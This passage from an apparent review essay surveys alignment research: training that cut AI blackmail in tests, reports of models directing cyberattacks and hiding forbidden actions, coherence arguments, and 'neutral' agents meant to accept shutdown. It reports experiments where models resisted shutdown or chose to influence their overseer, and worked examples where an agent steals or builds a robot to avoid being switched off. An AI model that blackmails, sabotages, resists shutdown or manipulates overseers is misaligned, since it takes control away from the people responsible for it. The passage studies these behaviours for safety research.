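Adding reasons to the examples cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%, even though the model behaved well in both sets of examples. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give a thoughtful answer. The model still learned to behave well in tests where it faced a dilemma itself and could take action.

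The researchers also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct, which training on cases like the tests did not reduce. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, even compared with one trained on the 85-million-token set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so the training had made the tests a worse guide to behaviour elsewhere.

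Claude had rewritten the advice in each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour in the tests was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

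Some inconsistencies depended on wording alone. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered questions about "what Claude thinks" differently from questions about "what you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A name shouldn't affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so these models had not fully separated the principle from the character they had learned it with.

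The experiments are good evidence that reasons and variety help training carry over to new conditions, but they can't show whether the models now apply a principle or have only learned a wider set of rules. The arithmetic study shows how hard it is to tell which is happening from correct answers alone. The evidence also comes from one company's models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

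Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate what causes such behaviour. Such failures are getting harder to detect by reading what a model writes, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants to develop monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

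## What the evidence means for designing and predicting AI agents

Anthropic now has to investigate why its own models misbehave, which raises the question of how much a developer should understand a system before building it. Researchers were debating this well before today's models existed. They also disagree about whether we can predict what advanced AI systems will do by assuming their preferences will be coherent.

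### Knowing the ideal before trusting the heuristic

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing can't justify trust in a very capable system, because it may reach its goal in ways its designers never imagined. In one of their examples, an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its solution used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated circuit board would not have revealed this trick, because the simulation would have left out those computers.

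They therefore want designers to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should solve it. They think researchers can start defining the problem now, although nobody can explain why a system works before it exists.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model. No computer can search every possible game, so practical programs rely on heuristics, such as counting the pieces. But the full tree of moves and replies defines what such a heuristic estimates, which is who would win if both sides played perfectly. Without that idea, they say, it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic. The idea was not obvious. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from what came before. Claude Shannon described the ideal solution in 1950.

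Research on simple heuristics gives this argument some support. Parpart and colleagues showed that a Bayesian method approaches tallying as its prior belief that all cues matter equally gets stronger. Someone who knows this can work out in advance where tallying is likely to fail, which they couldn't do from its past scores alone.

But chess is a small world. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for agents in the open world, and they admit that much of the theory is missing. The theory doesn't yet explain how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, treat logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, or reason about agents more intelligent than itself. Logical induction is one result of this research programme.

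### Reasoning that nobody designed

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor distinguishes top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the system develops for itself. In the Go program AlphaGo, the top level includes a search through possible moves and a method of learning from games against itself. The subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the trained network that suggests moves.

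Taylor used this distinction to explain the worry behind the agenda. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will have to be good at predicting consequences and making plans. If development continues as usual, this ability will arise in a subsystem, because nobody knows how to write it down. It will probably come with a goal that nobody chose, and a powerful system with such a goal could cause a catastrophe. Researchers could prevent this if they found a simple core of good reasoning and built it into the top level. Taylor added that the reasons for looking for that core in decision theory were mostly intuitions that were hard to argue for.

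Soares replied that he didn't think anyone had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system, and that he would be less worried if such understanding were necessary. Another commenter doubted that there was a simple core to find and expected subsystems to be collections of tricks with no short, complete description. That description fits well with what Nikankin and colleagues later found about arithmetic in four language models.

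### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey explained his reservations about this research. He led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had funded Soares and Fallenstein's institute. He agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He put the chance that such a theory would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%, and thought it especially unlikely if advanced systems came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. He also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers supported the work.

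Dewey had more hope for systems that learn to reason from human examples and feedback. Such a system need not copy human judgement perfectly, because even a rough idea of what people want is enough to know that it should ask them and not manipulate them. It might also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially of this kind, was more promising. Overall, he gave a 10% chance that a mature theory of ideal agents would significantly help to make advanced AI safe. He still wanted to fund some work on the theory, partly because few others would.

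Soares answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This small decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later, and he feared that early choices in AI could be just as hard to undo. He expected AI software to have bugs, but thought that most serious flaws would stop a system from working. He cited the work of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as examples of theory that had proved useful.

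Companies now build their most capable systems by training large networks, mostly on human text and feedback, which is much closer to what Dewey expected than to an agent derived from axioms. But his optimism depended on developers becoming confident that a system reasons in ways people would approve of, and they can't yet reliably establish that. The misbehaviour Lindsey reports is evidence of this, and Rabanser and colleagues found only uneven progress in models' ability to recognise their own failures.

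In Taylor's terms, nearly all of a language model's reasoning is subsystem reasoning. The developers know exactly how they adjusted the model's billions of numbers, but not what the adjusted numbers compute. Soares and his colleagues correctly expected this gap. But so far researchers have learned more about trained networks by looking inside them than by deducing what an ideal agent would do.

### General values instead of detailed rules

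Developers also have to decide what to teach a model about situations nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance on model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions.

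OpenAI has therefore kept fixed rules where it can say in advance what a model must not do, and relies on values elsewhere. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work, because training on the reasons for good conduct carried over to new situations better than training on examples alone. But a list of values, unlike a utility function, does not specify how to trade one value against another. The travel assistant had sensible values too, saving time and saving money, but no fixed rate of exchange between them. A model that has to weigh honesty against care could be just as inconsistent from one conversation to the next.

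Worked examples could show a model how to strike such balances. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. We also don't know yet how well the revision works, because OpenAI's current models don't fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

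### Predicting agents from the threat of exploitation

Rice and Manheim (2022) point out in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that some supporters of this research want a theory precise enough to build one safe agent from the ground up, while others want a theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent, including one whose workings nobody understands. The second aim is much harder to achieve, but it is the relevant one if companies keep training systems they can't explain.

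Expected utility theory is the obvious candidate. Bales breaks the argument for using it into three premises. The first, *exploitability*, is that for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, some series of trades guarantees a loss to any agent that violates it. The second, *avoidance*, is that advanced AI will not be vulnerable to such losses. The third, *informativeness*, is that we can make useful predictions about a system once we know that it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Bales rejects all three, but he thinks weaker versions may survive.

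The exploitation argument for continuity fails because, as Gustafsson concedes, an agent that violates this axiom pays for a tiny reduction in risk rather than for nothing. Bales argues that a capable AI system might have good reason to do so. A system built to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum for any reduction in the chance of it. A swindler who offered to prevent such suffering for £100 could still fail, because the system would consider whether the £100 might do more good elsewhere. Bales accepts the exploitation arguments for the other three axioms. This concedes too much on completeness, since Thornley's policy protects agents with preferential gaps from exploitation.

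The case for Avoidance is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all work to make AI more capable, and this should remove weaknesses that lose money. Bales replies that competition has not removed them from companies. Suppose three directors vote on where to open an office:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Rome | Oslo | Paris |
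| Bob | Oslo | Paris | Rome |
| Carol | Paris | Rome | Oslo |

The board prefers Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome, and Rome to Oslo, each by two votes to one. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because majority voting has other advantages.

Bales also questions whether coherence is worth the effort. Anyone in a position to exploit circular preferences could often cheat a perfectly coherent agent too, by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the market. Developers could also put the effort of making a system coherent into teaching it something more useful, such as how markets work. An AI system might not want a coherent successor either. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a transitive successor has to lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider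 a change for the worse.

Saying that an agent maximises utility is uninformative on its own because, as Shah argued, any behaviour maximises some utility function. To predict what a system will do, we also need to know something about its goals. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or assuming that successful systems will have fairly simple goals. But he recognises that our predictions may then depend more on what we know about the goals than on the assumption that the system maximises utility.

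### When incoherence creates pressure

Grace makes a more modest claim. In her view, incoherence gives an agent a reason to change, but the reason may be too weak to matter. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, lists four conditions for an agent to become more coherent without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
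- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of a loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Grace also thinks that if the agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, although either change would make it coherent. It would then pursue its original goals with less waste, just as a company gets more done with one chief executive than with three who take turns and undo each other's work. This is a plausible answer to Shah, because an agent that starts out wanting money or points will probably end up with a more consistent version of the same goal.

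AI Impacts doesn't estimate how strong the pressure toward consistency is. The studies of people suggest that it is strong when the same loss keeps recurring and the person can see its cause. Preference reversals almost disappeared after several rounds of arbitrage but persisted in ordinary repeated markets. Training can similarly correct an AI system's inconsistency if developers reward results that the inconsistency spoils. It has little to correct when the choice hardly matters, which may be why models that rank clearly different investments consistently still choose by position when two are about equally good.

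Opponents who adapt should increase the pressure on an agent to be consistent, because they search for weaknesses instead of finding them by chance. But they will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. The programs that beat the Go program KataGo did not rely on it having inconsistent preferences, so an agent needs general robustness to survive such opponents, and consistency is only part of that.

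An agent that can modify itself meets Grace's fourth condition but not necessarily the third. Bales's successor example shows why an agent with circular preferences might be reluctant to give up one of them. An agent with preferential gaps has even less reason to change, since it can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

This last point matters for safety because *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes deliberately building agents with preferential gaps, to ensure that they let people switch them off even if their other goals are bad.

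Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one. If the long run becomes slightly more rewarding, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short run becomes slightly more rewarding, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. The agent is safe only when the two are exactly tied, which is rare. Commenting online as EJT, Thornley blames the coherence arguments for the failure of earlier attempts to solve the problem. In his account, researchers assumed complete preferences because they thought agents without them would waste resources.

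Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean everything that happens to an agent until its shutdown. His agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. They have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, and this gap remains however much either is improved. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

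In practice an agent rarely knows how long it will run. From the gap and several further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for such cases. An expected-utility maximiser values an option X at

Σ P(l | X) × u(X | l),

where the sum runs over possible trajectory lengths l, P(l | X) is the probability of that length if the agent chooses X, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. A neutral agent, as he calls it, leaves out the probabilities and maximises

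Σ u(X | l).

Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can spend £1 on making an early shutdown less likely:

| Option | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | £1 | £3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | £0 | £2 | 90% |

The maximiser resists because it expects £1.80 from resisting and £1.20 from allowing shutdown. The neutral agent compares £1 + £3 for allowing with £0 + £2 for resisting, so it allows shutdown. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it stops, though it may know that it can. It can still plan ahead. If it can earn £1 now or £3 later, it compares £1 + £1 with £0 + £3 and waits for the £3.

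### Training small agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried to train such agents in a single simple grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and a small language model. Their agents move around grids of up to five squares by five, collecting coins before shutdown. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and reach a coin worth 4.

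The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, it receives

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

for a coin of value c. Here m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first attempt's length on the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it has no memory, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as that length allows.

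The researchers scored usefulness as the share of the available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Neutrality was 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose two lengths equally often. These are the results on grids and questions that the agents had not seen in training:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network (PPO algorithm), ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
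| Network (PPO algorithm), new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network (A2C algorithm), ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Network (A2C algorithm), new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary reward | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new reward | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The language model answered multiple-choice questions about grids instead of moving through them. In 1,000 test questions, the version with the ordinary reward always chose to press the button and take the larger coin. The other version made the same choice 436 times. The other 564 times, it chose to take the smaller coin without pressing the button.

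The most relevant test had only 100 questions. The model could either influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight, or leave the overseer alone and do better for any given length of run. The ordinary version chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral version 47%. Although this is a large drop, a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer. A model that had learned to answer such questions at random would do so about 50% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the training produced the attitude Thornley wants.

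### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents less useful. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever a longer run lets it collect more coins. A neutral one presses it only half the time, even if the longer run would bring a thousand times as many. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss because it compares only runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure how well agents do overall.

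Thornley himself describes a more worrying problem. Suppose an agent can earn £1 honestly or steal £2. It earns another £100 if it is still running the next day, but stealing gives it a 99% chance of being shut down first. Honest work brings in £100 on average and theft only £3. Yet theft pays £1 more whether the agent is shut down or not, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and train it to care about not stealing. That is reasonable for small thefts, but less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act does serious damage.

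A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it has already earned £2 and is waiting for news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the news is bad, it will run for another day and earn nothing more. If the news is good, another day would earn it £3, but there is an 80% chance that it will be shut down first. The agent could build a robot now that lowers this chance to 20%. With the robot, more of the long runs follow good news, so average earnings in a long run rise from £2.50 to £3.33. The agent would therefore build the robot if it cost less than about 42p, but would pay nothing to resist shutdown once the news had arrived.

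This reversal violates independence, so neutral agents violate a second axiom as well as completeness. Thornley recognises that money pumps that exploit violations of independence might give such agents a reason to change their own preferences. He thinks they are unlikely to do much harm this way, because binding oneself in advance uses up resources and a neutral agent won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing from people who could stop it. Both points are plausible, but they depend on how many resources the binding and hiding would take in practice.

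Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify these drawbacks. When his dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, it still drops the thing if told to. Likewise, an AI system that would rather keep running might still stop when asked, especially if it takes the request as a sign that continuing could be disastrous. He reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned 13 models that they would be shut down partway through a list of mathematics problems. Three of the most capable avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the figures fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

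These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. They are weaker evidence about an agent that understands the request but doesn't care what people want, which is the case Thornley is trying to guard against.

Neutrality is useful as a safeguard only if it is easier to instil than good values, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Thornley is optimistic because neutrality is a simple condition that doesn't depend on complicated human preferences, and because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. But good behaviour in familiar tests can fail to carry over, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find out whether neutrality carries over better, researchers will have to test agents that do real work and have real ways to avoid being switched off.
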